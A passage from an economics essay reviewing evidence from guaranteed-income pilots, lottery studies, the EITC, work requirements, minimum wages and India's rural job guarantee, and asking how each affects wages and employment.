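In Seattle and Denver, only about half of the 4,800 families received support, and those families were spread across two metropolitan areas. If one of them turned down a job, the employer could hire somebody else at the same pay, as the language school in Paris could when only one applicant in twenty had a better benefit. The trials could show how a guarantee affects a family's work, but not whether employers would raise pay if everyone on low pay had the same guarantee.

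Suppose a national plan cut the hours people offered in a low-wage labor market by 7%, Burtless's average for husbands. If employers buy 0.5% fewer hours for each 1% rise in pay, wages would have to rise by about 14% to bring the hours employers want down to the hours on offer. If machines are a close substitute and employers buy 2% fewer hours for each 1% rise, wages would rise by only about 3.5%. If wages were already at the ceiling set by the cost of machines, they would not rise.

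Widerquist notes that higher wages should lead people to resume some of the work they gave up. The trials suggest this effect would be small among men, whose hours hardly changed when their take-home pay did. Economists who simulated the effect on wages disagreed about its size. One found that employers' response would be small, and another found that a guarantee would tend to raise low-skill wages.

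One part of the Manitoba trial covered a whole town, Dauphin, where every low-income family could claim the guarantee, so employers could not hire from a large pool of people without it. But the organizers did not choose Dauphin at random, and nobody has digitized the residents' surveys, so researchers have had to study work there through administrative records.

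## What unconditional cash pilots found

Recipients in a guaranteed income pilot keep the whole payment whatever they earn, so, unlike in the negative income tax trials, any change in how much they work comes from the income effect alone. American charities, cities and researchers have started more than 120 of these pilots since 2017, and there have also been trials in Germany and Finland. Recipients in the largest American pilots tended to work slightly less. In the pilots where researchers asked, recipients did not require higher pay than other people to take a job.

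### The OpenResearch trial in Illinois and Texas

The most thorough American evidence comes from a trial that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund. From November 2020 to October 2023, two nonprofits paid 1,000 randomly selected people $1,000 a month each and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month each (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). Participants were 21 to 40 years old and lived in 19 counties in and around Chicago and Dallas. Their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%. People on federal disability benefits or in subsidized housing could not join, because they might have lost that support by taking the cash.

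The $50 payments helped keep the control group in touch, and 96% of participants answered the final survey. The researchers also obtained the earnings records that employers file with state unemployment insurance agencies. The table shows results from the paper's September 2025 revision. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the payment | 95% confidence interval |
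|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | 63% | −3.9 points | −7.2 to −0.6 |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.4 | −2.6 to −0.1 |
| Average spell without a job | 7.8 months | +0.8 months | +0.2 to +1.4 |
| Job applications in three months | 5.5 | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Lowest hourly wage people would accept | $18.30 | −$0.28 | −$1.28 to +$0.72 |
| Hourly wage of people with jobs | $17.26 | −$0.11 | −$0.80 to +$0.60 |

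Most of the drop in hours came from people who had no job, and little came from people working shorter weeks. Employers may not have offered shorter weeks, since 44% of participants with jobs said before the payments began that they would prefer different hours. Recipients spent the extra time mostly on leisure, and did not spend noticeably more time on childcare or training. They became more interested in starting a business, but hardly any more of them started one.

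Excluding the payments, recipients' own income fell by about $1,800 a year and their household income by about $3,300. Partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did. For each dollar of cash, a household earned about 29 cents less and ended up about 71 cents better off. Couples in the Seattle and Denver trials ended up better off by only about a third of their extra support.

Vivalt and colleagues estimate an income elasticity of about −0.15 for hours worked, a stronger response than Hoynes and Rothstein assumed. Hoynes and Rothstein estimated that giving every adult $12,000 a year would cut hours worked by at most 3.3%. Using Vivalt and colleagues' elasticity raises that estimate to about 5%. The effect on a whole population could be larger, because participants above the poverty line seem to have cut back more than poorer ones.

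### Pay and job quality in the OpenResearch trial

Recipients did not name higher reservation wages than the control group, apply for better-paid work or end up in it. At least one of these would be expected if cash let people hold out for better jobs. The jobs they applied for paid the same on average. In both groups, about one jobseeker in six would take any job on offer, and people said they were willing to search for about seven months. Recipients were about 5 percentage points more likely to insist on flexible hours and 6 points more likely to insist on interesting or meaningful work. With so many questions asked, a few differences this large could arise by chance, and neither is statistically significant after correcting for that.

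Only 1,068 participants answered the reservation wage question, and the related questions went only to people looking for work. The result therefore probably leaves out people who stopped looking because of the cash, and they may have had the highest reservation wages.

Recipients were 6 percentage points more likely to have looked for a job, but those who applied for any sent about two fewer applications than the control group's average of 11.5. They applied for similar jobs at a slower rate, much as people with longer unemployment insurance did, but their time out of work rose by less. Recipients had roughly $220 a week more than the control group, about what unemployment insurance would have paid many of them. On Cohen and Ganong's estimates, doubling a benefit of that size would lengthen unemployment by about a third, but in this trial spells without a job grew by about 10%. The cash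 gave people less reason to delay than unemployment insurance does, because they kept it when they took a job.

To measure job quality, the researchers asked 35 questions about hours, benefits, pay, stability and daily life at work. The answers hardly differed between the groups, and the researchers could rule out an average wage gain above about 60 cents an hour, or 3.5%. The economists they asked to predict the results were fairly accurate about employment but expected hourly pay to rise.

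The comparison covers only people with jobs. If the cash led people in the worst jobs to quit, average pay among the rest should have risen, but it did not.

### The German trial

In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") paid €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years from June 2021. More than two million people applied. Bernhard and colleagues compared 107 recipients with 1,580 people who received no monthly payment. All of them were 21 to 40, lived alone and had a personal income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, and none had been unemployed for more than a year. The researchers matched most of them to social security records.

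| Outcome | Effect of the payment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in any job | −0.3 points | −5.2 to +4.6 |
| Share of time in full-time work | −5.1 points | −10.4 to +0.2 |
| Share of time in part-time work | +3.0 points | −3.1 to +9.1 |
| Hours worked per week (survey) | −1.3 | −3.3 to +0.6 |
| Share who had moved to a new employer | −4.0 points | −10.5 to +2.5 |
| Lowest monthly take-home pay for a new job (survey) | −€73 | −€238 to +€92 |
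| Pay cut they would accept before quitting (survey) | −0.2 points | −1.7 to +1.3 |

Recipients were as likely as the control group to have a job. A few seem to have switched from full-time to part-time work, though every interval in the table includes zero. The point estimates imply that the government would have lost about €94 per recipient a month in taxes and social insurance contributions, or nearly 8% of the payment.

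Recipients sent fewer job applications than the control group, 1.0 every six months compared with 1.5, and spent about half an hour a week looking at other jobs compared with almost an hour. Bernhard and colleagues had expected recipients to move to jobs with lower pay and better conditions, but recipients seem to have felt less need to leave the jobs they had.

If cash made it easier to quit, recipients should be willing to quit over a smaller pay cut than the control group. Recipients said they would accept a cut of 10.6% before quitting, and the control group said 10.8%. The German and OpenResearch results both rule out a rise in stated reservation wages of more than about 4%.

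The German and American results on employment are compatible, although they look different. The German trial had only 107 recipients, too few to distinguish no effect from a 4-point drop in employment. The drop in weekly hours was nearly identical in the two trials. OpenResearch's participants were poorer, and only 58% of them had a job when the trial began, so they may also have had weaker ties to an employer.

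### The Finnish trial

In 2017 and 2018 Finland replaced the basic unemployment benefit of 2,000 unemployed people with an unconditional payment of about the same size, €560 a month, which they kept even if they found a job. Recipients were hardly richer while out of work, but they gained more from taking a job. According to Bernhard and colleagues, Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen compared them with people still on the ordinary benefit and found no effect on employment.

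In the worked example, letting people keep their support when they took a job cut the lowest wage they would accept from $12.50 an hour to $5. If Finnish jobseekers had responded the same way, more of them should have found work. Perhaps few of them had been turning down jobs over pay. Being willing to work for less doesn't help someone who receives no offers, or whose offers all pay more than the old limit.

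### Why the American pilots disagree

Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots in the United States*, reviewed 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. The pilots paid about $481 million to nearly 41,000 people, but only 30 assigned the payments at random and published results on employment. Across those 30, the payments raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest they lowered it by 3.2 points.

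The four largest pilots were the OpenResearch trial, where Corinth and Mayhew estimated an effect of −4.1 points, and those in Los Angeles (−4 points), Compton (−5) and Chelsea, Massachusetts (+0.2). Chelsea made the smallest payments for the shortest time, $400 a month for nine months. Effects in the other 26 pilots ranged from −18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to +20 in Denver.

Small samples explain much of this spread. Half of the 30 pilots had 151 recipients or fewer. If a pilot compares 151 recipients with 175 other people, and about half of each group have jobs, chance alone can easily produce an employment gap of up to 11 percentage points in either direction. A pilot of that size would usually fail to detect a true 4-point drop in employment, and could well show a gain.

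Averaging many small pilots cancels out most of this noise. The 26 smaller pilots average +1.4 points, and chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference between that and −3.2.

One possible reason is dropout. Among the pilots that reported it, an average of 37% of participants left the study or stopped answering surveys. If 37% of recipients dropped out and were 10 points less likely to have a job than those who stayed, while the control group had no such gap, the survey would overstate recipients' employment by 3.7 points. That is enough to hide almost the whole OpenResearch effect. Dropout can also bias results the other way. The Los Angeles pilot lost 55% of its participants, so its result of −4 points is less reliable than would normally be expected from a study with 3,202 recipients.

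Estimates also depend on the source of the data, and most pilots rely on surveys alone. In the OpenResearch trial, Vivalt and colleagues found a drop in employment of 2.2 percentage points in the surveys and 6.6 points in employers' records. Their main estimate of 3.9 points combines the two. The records covered fewer people and missed gig and contract work, but recipients did not report moving into it. Some recipients may have overstated how much they worked, since the payments seem to have made them think less well of people without jobs. Surveys alone would have shown a smaller effect that chance could plausibly explain.

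Some pilots also count unpaid care at home as employment. In Baltimore, where the pilot raised employment by 7 percentage points, Corinth and Mayhew could not separate unpaid household work from paid jobs. Every pilot overlapped with the pandemic or its aftermath, when the federal government was also sending money to households and the job market was changing quickly.

The payments raised household income by 18% to 87%, depending on the pilot, but Corinth and Mayhew found no sign that larger increases led people to work less. They did find slightly larger drops in employment where participants had higher incomes, which agrees with the OpenResearch results.

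Cash seems to increase work in poorer countries. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash*, quotes a summary of 115 studies of 72 programs in low- and middle-income countries, in which labor supply rose on average. One possible explanation is that many people there work for themselves and lack the money for tools, stock or livestock, which is true of few low-paid employees in Chicago or Dallas.

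### Pilots that reported in 2026

Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) is more favorable. It reviews over 40 American pilots, including some that the organization helped fund, and its main finding is that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programs. That count gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,202, and it includes studies without random assignment. Many pilots began in 2021 and 2022, as the job market was recovering, so recipients might have found more work even without the cash. In the 30 randomized pilots, the share of people with any job rose in 13, fell in 15 and stayed the same in 2. Full-time work could still have risen in some pilots where overall employment did not.

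In the city of Alameda, in the San Francisco Bay Area, 150 people received $1,000 a month for two years. Abt Global's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) reports that recipients built up savings, were less likely to go into debt and felt less stress. Corinth and Mayhew's table gives an employment effect of −7 points from the interim report, but with so few participants the true effect could be zero. A pilot in Alameda County paid the same amount for two years to 67 young people who had left foster care (Chapin Hall, 2026), too few to detect anything but a very large effect on work.

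Google helped fund other Bay Area pilots, which paid about $1,300 a month for a year. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), a reporter who followed recipients describes a mother who supported her toddler, her own mother and her sister while attending community college. Such accounts don't show how much recipients would have worked without the money.

### Lottery winners

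Lotteries also give people money at random, often far more than a pilot can afford. Estimates of how much winners cut back vary. Golosov and colleagues found that American winners earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. Cesarini and colleagues found a smaller response in Sweden, with an income elasticity of −0.17, as did Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote in an earlier American study. OpenResearch's participants earned 16 cents less per dollar, or 29 cents less counting the whole household.

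Some of the gap comes from how researchers convert a lump sum into yearly income. They usually assume that winners spread the money over the rest of their lives. For someone with N years left and an interest rate of r, the share to spend each year is

share = [r ÷ (1 + r)] ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^(−N)]

assuming that they discount the future at the same rate. For a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80, N is 51. With r at 2.5%, the share is 3.4% a year, or about 10% over three years.

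OpenResearch's participants used much more of their payments than this rule implies. Recipients received $950 a month more than the control group, so under the rule they would have used only about $95 of it each month and saved the rest. Instead, their own earnings fell by about $150 a month, they spent at least $300 more on goods and services, and their savings barely grew.

When Vivalt and colleagues assume that recipients saved nothing, their estimates roughly match the lottery results. People may treat a monthly payment as spending money and a jackpot as wealth. Lottery players also tend to earn more than the people who join these pilots, and in both kinds of study, people with higher incomes cut back on work more.

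### What a payment with an end date shows

The negative income tax trials temporarily reduced the income people lost by working less. The cash pilots did not, so their short length is more likely to understate the response to a permanent payment. At 2.5% interest, $1,000 a month for life is worth about $350,000 to a 30-year-old, about ten times the $36,000 that OpenResearch's recipients got. People who plan over their whole lives should respond much more strongly to a permanent payment. People who treat the money as monthly income, as these recipients seem to have done, might respond about as they did in the trial.

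The lottery studies suggest a range of effects on earnings from a permanent payment. The Swedish elasticity is close to OpenResearch's. The American estimate of 52 cents in lost earnings per dollar implies that $12,000 a year would lower earnings by about $6,200, roughly two to three times the response in the OpenResearch trial.

Recipients also seem to have prepared for the end of the payments. In the OpenResearch trial, the gap in employment widened over time and then began to narrow, as recipients did more to look for work in the final year. The smaller gap that remained after the payments stopped could be due to chance. In the German trial, the drop in earnings was largest in the middle. People who know that the money will stop have a reason to stay in work, since a long time out of work can lower their later pay. Where they could, Corinth and Mayhew used employment at the time of the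 last payment. Some recipients may already have been returning to work by then, so the averages may understate the effect in the middle of a pilot.

A permanent payment could also affect choices that a temporary one hardly affects, such as whether to train for a different career or when to retire. Corinth and Mayhew add that it might change attitudes toward work, and that results from any pilot may not carry over to a job market that AI has transformed. Recipients in Texas cut back on work more than those in Illinois, possibly because jobs were growing faster in Texas and people could expect to find another one if they quit. If AI made jobs scarce, recipients might hold on to the ones they had.

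## How wage subsidies and work requirements can lower the floor

Unlike the cash in the pilots, a wage subsidy goes only to people with jobs, so it gives people a reason to accept work they would otherwise refuse. In the worked example, a $300 payment only for people with jobs cut the lowest wage a person would accept from $5 an hour to zero. More people then compete for the same jobs, and employers can offer less.

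### How part of a subsidy reaches employers

Suppose 1,000 people in a town work in low-paid jobs at $10 an hour. For each extra dollar of hourly take-home pay, 100 more people want to work. For each dollar the wage falls, employers want 50 more workers. The government then adds $3 an hour to workers' pay.

If the wage stayed at $10, the $3 subsidy would raise take-home pay to $13 and 1,300 people would want jobs, but employers would still want only 1,000. The wage therefore falls to $8, where workers take home $11 and employers hire all 1,100 people who want jobs. Employers gain $2 of the $3 through lower pay, even though the government pays the whole subsidy to workers.

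The employers' share is the supply response divided by the sum of the supply and demand responses, here 100 ÷ (100 + 50), or two-thirds. The table shows how the split changes with the two responses.

| Extra people per $1 of take-home pay | Extra hires per $1 off the wage | Wage | Take-home pay | Jobs | Employers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | $8 | $11 | 1,100 | Two-thirds |
| 100 | 200 | $9 | $12 | 1,200 | One-third |
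| 25 | 50 | $9 | $12 | 1,050 | One-third |
| 100 | 0 | $7 | $10 | 1,000 | All |

Workers keep more of a wage subsidy when employers hire readily at slightly lower pay and when the subsidy draws few people into the labor market. A subsidy that draws many people into work therefore lowers wages more, unless employers have plenty of extra work to offer.

Rothstein (2009), in *Is the EITC Equivalent to an NIT?*, puts this in terms of elasticities. If σ is the percentage rise in labor supply when take-home pay rises by 1%, and ρ (a negative number) is the percentage change in employers' demand when the wage rises by 1%, then

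employers' share = σ ÷ (σ − ρ)

With Rothstein's preferred values, 0.75 for σ and −0.3 for ρ, the share is 71%. It drops to 43% if ρ is −1.

Workers who cannot claim the subsidy also lose. Suppose half the 1,000 people in the town have no children, and only parents get the $3. The wage falls to $9, so parents take home $12 with the subsidy, while 50 of the people without children stop working. The subsidy costs $1,800 an hour. Employers save about $1,000 an hour in wages, and nearly half of that comes out of the pay of people who receive nothing from the government.

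### Who gains from the Earned Income Tax Credit

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) pays up to about $4,500 a year to a family with one child and about $8,000 to a family with three or more, according to a Brookings event (2025). In *The General Equilibrium Incidence of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, Watson (2021) estimated that the credit cost $67 billion and subsidized 20% of workers, which is enough to affect wages in the jobs they compete for.

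Rothstein simulated two small additions to the 1992 tax system, an expansion of the EITC and a negative income tax for families with children that ended at the same income. Each cost the government one dollar. The simulation covers only women, because they claim most of the credit, and treats single and married women as separate labor markets.

| Effect per dollar of public spending | EITC expansion | Negative income tax |
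|---|---|---|
| Women's after-tax income if wages do not change | +$1.39 | +$0.38 |
| Women's after-tax income if wages adjust | +$0.73 | +$1.39 |
| Change in earnings from higher or lower wages | −$0.36 | +$0.55 |
| Government payment to single mothers | $0.55 | $0.67 |
| Single mothers' gain after wage changes | $0.24 | $0.85 |
| Gain for single women without children | −$0.23 | +$0.17 |

If wages stay fixed, the EITC looks far better than the negative income tax, because it draws single mothers into work while the negative income tax leads them to work less. Once wages adjust, the negative income tax looks better. Employers capture 55% of what the credit pays single mothers, and childless single women lose almost as much as single mothers gain. Married women's wages rise slightly because the credit shrinks as family income grows, which encourages some of them to stop working.

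Under the negative income tax, employers have to pay more because fewer women want jobs. The American trials were too small to test this.

How far to trust these results depends mostly on ρ. Rothstein took −0.3 from a research survey and two studies of the credit itself, but some immigration studies imply −2.5 or a still stronger response. At −2.5, the employers' share in the formula is only 23%. Rothstein also left out the taxes that would pay for either program. More than 40 cents of each negative income tax dollar goes to families with no earnings, so the program's advantage comes partly from women working less, which a government that wants more people in work may not count as a gain.

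Estimates from the credit's history are similar. *The Unintended Consequences of Encouraging Work* (Rothstein 2008) estimates that low-skill single mothers kept 70 cents of each dollar they received from the large expansion of the mid-1990s. Employers gained 72 cents, 43 of them from workers who could not claim the credit, and low-skill workers as a group gained less than 28 cents. Watson (2020), in a set of slides, estimates a smaller effect on women's pay, with each new dollar of credit lowering wages by 28 to 37 cents and raising earnings, including the credit, by 78 to 93 cents.

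### Does the credit draw people into work?

If the credit hardly changes how many people want jobs, σ is close to zero and so is the employers' share. Most economists have thought the credit does change how many people want jobs. Nichols and Rothstein's (2015) review, *The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)*, reports that the credit increases work among single mothers, slightly reduces it among married mothers and has almost no effect on men.

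Kleven (2024), in *The EITC and the Extensive Margin*, disputes the result for single mothers. He examined every federal and state reform since the credit began in 1975, mainly by comparing employment among single women with and without children before and after each one. The estimated effects from about 500 such comparisons are spread evenly around zero. The exception is the 1993 expansion, after which many more single mothers took jobs. Kleven argues that the booming economy and the welfare reform of those years explain the rise better than the credit does.

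Schanzenbach and Strain (2021), in *Employment Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, also studied all the federal expansions since 1975 and found robust evidence that the expansions raised employment. The two sides disagree mostly over which comparisons to trust, and many reforms were too small to settle the question.

Rothstein's simulation shows another weakness in comparing mothers with childless women. For each dollar of credit, single mothers earn 35 cents more through extra work, but childless single women earn 20 cents less because their wages fall and some stop working. A researcher who uses the childless women as a benchmark would count the 55-cent gap as new work, although the two groups' combined earnings rise by only 15 cents.

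If Kleven is right, the credit is mainly a transfer to families who would have worked anyway, and employers capture little of it by this route. His argument also casts some doubt on the wage estimates from the 1990s, because welfare reform was pushing many of the same women into the same jobs and could have lowered their pay even without the credit.

### When the subsidy goes through the payroll

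Employers can capture a subsidy even when it doesn't lead anyone to work more. In May 2014 Italy began paying €80 a month to almost every employee earning between €8,000 and €26,000 a year. Employers worked out who qualified and added the money to their pay.

*Firm-Level Incidence of Earned Income Tax Credits* (Zurla, 2024) compares the quarter of firms with the highest share of eligible staff with the next quarter. After the reform, eligible workers in the first group earned about 2% less than those in the second, or €272 a year, close to 30% of the credit. The gap came from lower wage rates, with little change in how much people worked. Firms gave existing staff smaller raises and fewer promotions, but the pay of new hires was not reduced in the same way. Workers earning slightly too much to qualify also earned less relative to their counterparts in the second group.

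The design compares firms with each other, so it cannot show the effect on the whole labor market. An earlier version, Zurla's *Firm Heterogeneity and the Incidence of Earned Income Tax Credits*, found no effect on gross wages at market level. Employers may have captured the bonus mainly in firms where most of the staff qualified and they could treat it as part of everyone's pay. American families, by contrast, receive the credit once a year as a tax refund, and their employers usually don't know who gets it.

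Subsidies paid to employers can also fail to raise the pay of low-wage workers. France gave firms a tax credit based on how many low-paid workers they employed, but according to *Who benefits from tax incentives?*, the credit raised the pay of existing staff in high-skill occupations and did not change the earnings of low-skill workers.

### Speenhamland

The best-known warning about wage subsidies comes from rural England. In May 1795, after a bad harvest, magistrates in Berkshire met in Speenhamland. They considered setting a minimum wage for farm workers but decided instead to top up low incomes out of local taxes, on a scale tied to the price of bread. When a gallon loaf cost one shilling, a working man was to have three shillings a week, plus one and a half for each member of his family.

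A couple with two children were due seven and a half shillings. If a farmer paid the man seven, the parish added half a shilling, and if the farmer paid five, the parish added two and a half. A wage cut cost the family nothing, so they had no reason to resist it. The parish was withdrawing aid at a rate of 100% from people who were expected to work, which gave employers more room to cut pay than the EITC does. At low earnings the EITC grows with pay, so a worker whose wages are cut also loses part of the credit.

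A royal commission concluded in 1834 that such allowances had lowered wages and made laborers idle, and Parliament restricted relief that year. Historians have since refuted much of its case. Mark Blaug argued in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law* (1963) that low wages came before the allowances. Parishes used them most in southern grain-growing counties, where farm work was seasonal and other jobs were scarce. Blaug later reexamined the commission's own survey and found that most parishes had stopped topping up regular wages by 1832. Fred Block and Margaret Somers, in *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (2003), show that the report relied heavily on selected testimony from local notables.

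George Boyer's *An Economic History of the English Poor Law* (1990) argues instead that farmers captured public money mainly by shifting part of the cost of seasonal unemployment to taxpayers who hired nobody. Large farmers dominated many parish governments. They laid workers off in winter and let the parish support them so that they stayed nearby until the harvest. Wage records from the period are too thin to rule out that allowances also depressed pay in particular parishes.

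### How work requirements weaken the option to refuse

A work requirement can lower the wage people will accept because those who refuse a job lose their support. In the worked example, this cut the lowest acceptable wage from $12.50 an hour to $5. If the job is worth $20 an hour to the employer and the worker gets 30% of the gains, the bargaining formula then gives a wage of $9.50 instead of $14.75. Pay hardly responded to better benefits in the Austrian reforms, which suggests that the effect on pay in existing jobs would be much smaller than this.

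Pay can also fall for people who never claimed benefits. In the earlier example of a town with 1,000 workers earning $10 an hour, suppose a new rule pushes 150 more people to look for work at any wage. The wage falls to $9 and employment rises by 50. All 150 find work, but 100 of them do so only because 100 existing workers quit jobs that no longer pay enough for them.

A work requirement in Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people on low incomes, acts much like a wage subsidy for those who must work to stay insured. They keep their coverage when they take a low-paid job, so long as their income stays under the program's limit. Someone who has to work 80 hours a month to keep insurance worth $400 a month to them would accept $5 an hour less for those hours than if the coverage were unconditional.

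All of this assumes that people respond to the rule by taking jobs. They may instead lose the support and go on as before.

### Evidence from food aid and Medicaid

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food, has long limited how many months adults without children can claim benefits unless they work or train. *Employed in a SNAP?* (Gray, Leive and colleagues, 2023) compared people in Virginia on either side of age 50, when the rule stopped applying. The requirement cut participation among the adults subject to it by about half, but the researchers found no sign that it raised employment.

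Arkansas was the first state to take Medicaid coverage away from people who did not meet a work requirement. From June 2018 it required adults in their thirties and forties to report 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019. *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers et al., 2019), a survey of residents of Arkansas and three other states, found no increase in employment. More than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt, so many people probably lost coverage because they had not reported their hours or did not know the rule.

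Neither study was designed to measure wages across a labor market. Since few extra people took jobs, there is little reason to expect that the rules lowered pay by adding applicants. But the people who lost support have less to fall back on the next time an employer offers them a poor job, whether or not they have a job now.

### The requirements enacted in 2025

A 2025 federal law extended work requirements in both programs. In Medicaid, adults who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's expansion must work, study or volunteer to get or keep coverage, unless they are exempt. Families USA's *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes this group as nearly all adults with incomes up to 138% of the poverty line, or $22,025 for a single person. Forty-one states, counting the District of Columbia, have adopted the expansion. It covered nearly 20 million people in 2025, according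 to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026).

States were due to start Medicaid work requirements by January 1, 2027. Nebraska began early, and Iowa set its start date for December 1, 2026. In November the federal government told states that they could wait until July to cut anyone off, but must still check who complies, according to KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). States have until December 11 to decide, and about a dozen have said they will wait. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes. The rules for proving that someone is too ill to work are also in dispute, and an October court ruling made that exemption easier to obtain, according to KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law Medicaid Work Requirements*.

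The SNAP changes are already in force in most of the country. They extend the work requirement to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest children are 14 to 17. Participation fell 14%, from 41.7 million people in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, which ABC News reports was faster than forecasters had expected. In Arizona, participation fell by about half, which state officials blamed on trouble implementing the new rules. These counts don't measure how many people left because they found work, but hiring is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Arizona's.

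### Combining a subsidy with a legal minimum wage

Employers capture a subsidy by cutting pay, which a legal minimum wage can prevent. The table uses the earlier example of a town where every worker receives a subsidy of $3 an hour. Before the subsidy, 1,000 people worked there at $10 an hour.

| Legal minimum wage | Wage | Take-home pay | Jobs | People who want a job but cannot find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
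| None | $8 | $11 | 1,100 | 0 |
| $9 | $9 | $12 | 1,050 | 150 |
| $10 | $10 | $13 | 1,000 | 300 |
| $12 | $12 | $15 | 900 | 600 |

A minimum wage of $10 lets workers keep the whole subsidy. Nobody who had a job before loses it, but the 100 extra jobs are not created, and 300 people who want to work for $13 cannot. A minimum wage of $12 also removes 100 of the original jobs.

Whether a minimum wage is worth the lost jobs depends on who goes without them. David Lee and Emmanuel Saez, in *Optimal Minimum Wage Policy in Competitive Labor Markets* (2012), assume that it is the people who wanted the jobs least. The first small rise in the minimum then gives every remaining worker more money, while the people it displaces lose almost nothing because they barely wanted the job. Under that assumption, a government that wants to help low-paid workers should combine a minimum wage with a wage subsidy.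 The subsidy raises incomes, and the minimum prevents wages from falling in response.

This is a strong assumption. If employers choose among applicants at random, or prefer those with more schooling, some of the people who needed the work most will be left out. The benefit of a small rise in the minimum wage is then no longer much larger than the harm.

The Economic Policy Institute, an American research group that favors higher minimum wages, makes a more practical case for the combination. It argues that no legal minimum can plausibly be high enough to support many families by itself, so they also need the credit, and that the minimum stops employers from offsetting the credit with lower pay. Where employers have the power to set wages, as in the earlier example of a single employer, a moderate minimum can raise both pay and employment. Whether or not employers have that power, a minimum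 above what a person's work is worth, or above the cost of a machine that does the same work, makes that person too expensive to hire.

### The case for subsidies

Rothstein describes Saez's 2002 theoretical argument that if people mainly decide whether to work, and seldom adjust their hours, the best way to support low incomes looks much like the EITC. Studies of the credit do find that people who already have jobs change their hours little.

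The person whose $300 of weekly support ends when they start work needs $12.50 an hour, but their skills earn $10. A subsidy of $3 an hour brings their pay to $520 a week. After the $200 cost of working they have $320, slightly more than they had on support. The government now spends $120 a week on them instead of $300, and the employer gets $400 worth of work that nobody did before. If employers responded to the subsidy by cutting the wage more than 50 cents an hour, the person would go back to support and the government would lose the saving.

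The credit also has effects beyond wages. Nichols and Rothstein report large effects on poverty and on children's later outcomes. In *The Long-Run Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, Neumark and Shirley find that women exposed to a more generous credit while unmarried with school-age children earned more at 40, though the sample was small. Early work experience may explain the higher earnings.

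The case for a wage subsidy is weaker when someone's work is worth less than it costs them to do it. Suppose a person with no other support is offered a 40-hour job at a market wage of $4 an hour, and working would cost them $200 a week. They would refuse, because the job pays only $160. A subsidy of $2 an hour would persuade them to take it and leave them $40 a week better off, but it would cost the government $80. Giving them $40 directly would help them just as much for half the money. The subsidy is better only if the job benefits the person, or the people around them, in ways beyond the pay and the output.

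## How a job guarantee sets a floor

If a job guarantee offers everyone a public job at $15 an hour, a private employer who pays $12 for equally hard work will lose staff unless it raises pay or makes the job more pleasant. The public wage then becomes the effective wage floor.

The floor can hold even if nobody takes a public job, as Kasy and Lehner point out in their Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief. The single employer in the earlier example made the most profit by paying $14 an hour and hiring 60 people, each producing $20 of work an hour. Once a public job pays $15, nobody will work for $14, so the employer raises its wage to $15. It hires all 70 people willing to work at that wage, since each still brings in $5 an hour more than they cost. Pay and private employment both rise, and the public program employs no one.

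Where employers compete for workers, the program has to hire people. In the example town, where 1,000 people earn $10 an hour, a public job at $12 forces private employers to pay $12, and they cut 100 jobs. At that wage 1,200 people want to work, so the program employs 300, which costs $3,600 an hour in total wages. A legal minimum wage of $12 would raise private pay by the same amount but leave those 300 people without work.

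### What makes the offer credible

How much a public job raises the lowest wage people will accept depends on their chance of getting it. Suppose someone would otherwise work for as little as $5 an hour, and half of all applicants for a $15 public job get a place. Applying is worth about $10 an hour to this person, so a private employer can hire them for about $10.

Late payment also weakens the offer. If people have to borrow at 10% a month while they wait two months for their pay, a $15 hourly wage is worth about $12.40. A more distant work site that adds $40 a week in travel costs takes another dollar off the hourly value of a full-time job.

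### India's rural employment guarantee

India's rural employment law of 2005 guaranteed every rural household at least 100 days a year of paid, unskilled manual work. According to PRS Legislative Research's *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*, a state that did not provide work within 15 days had to pay an unemployment allowance.

The scheme started in poorer districts and reached the rest later. *Labor Market Effects of Social Programs* (Imbert and Papp, 2015) compares trends in the two groups, and their working paper, *Equilibrium Distributional Impacts of Government Employment Programs*, gives the main figures. Public work rose by 0.3 days a month more per prime-aged person in the early districts than elsewhere, an increase equal to 1.3% of private employment. Wages for casual labor rose by 4.5%, and low-skill workers did 1.6% less private work. Both changes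 occurred mainly in the dry season, when the scheme provides most of its work. Employers therefore cut private work by about 0.36% for each 1% rise in wages (1.6 ÷ 4.5), close to the response Rothstein assumed for American employers.

Poorer districts might have developed differently even without the scheme. Zimmermann (2012) therefore compared districts just above and just below the cutoff for joining early, and found that private wages rose substantially for women but not for men, mostly during the main farming season, with little sign of lost private jobs. Both studies found that the scheme raised some private wages, but they differ on whose wages rose and when.

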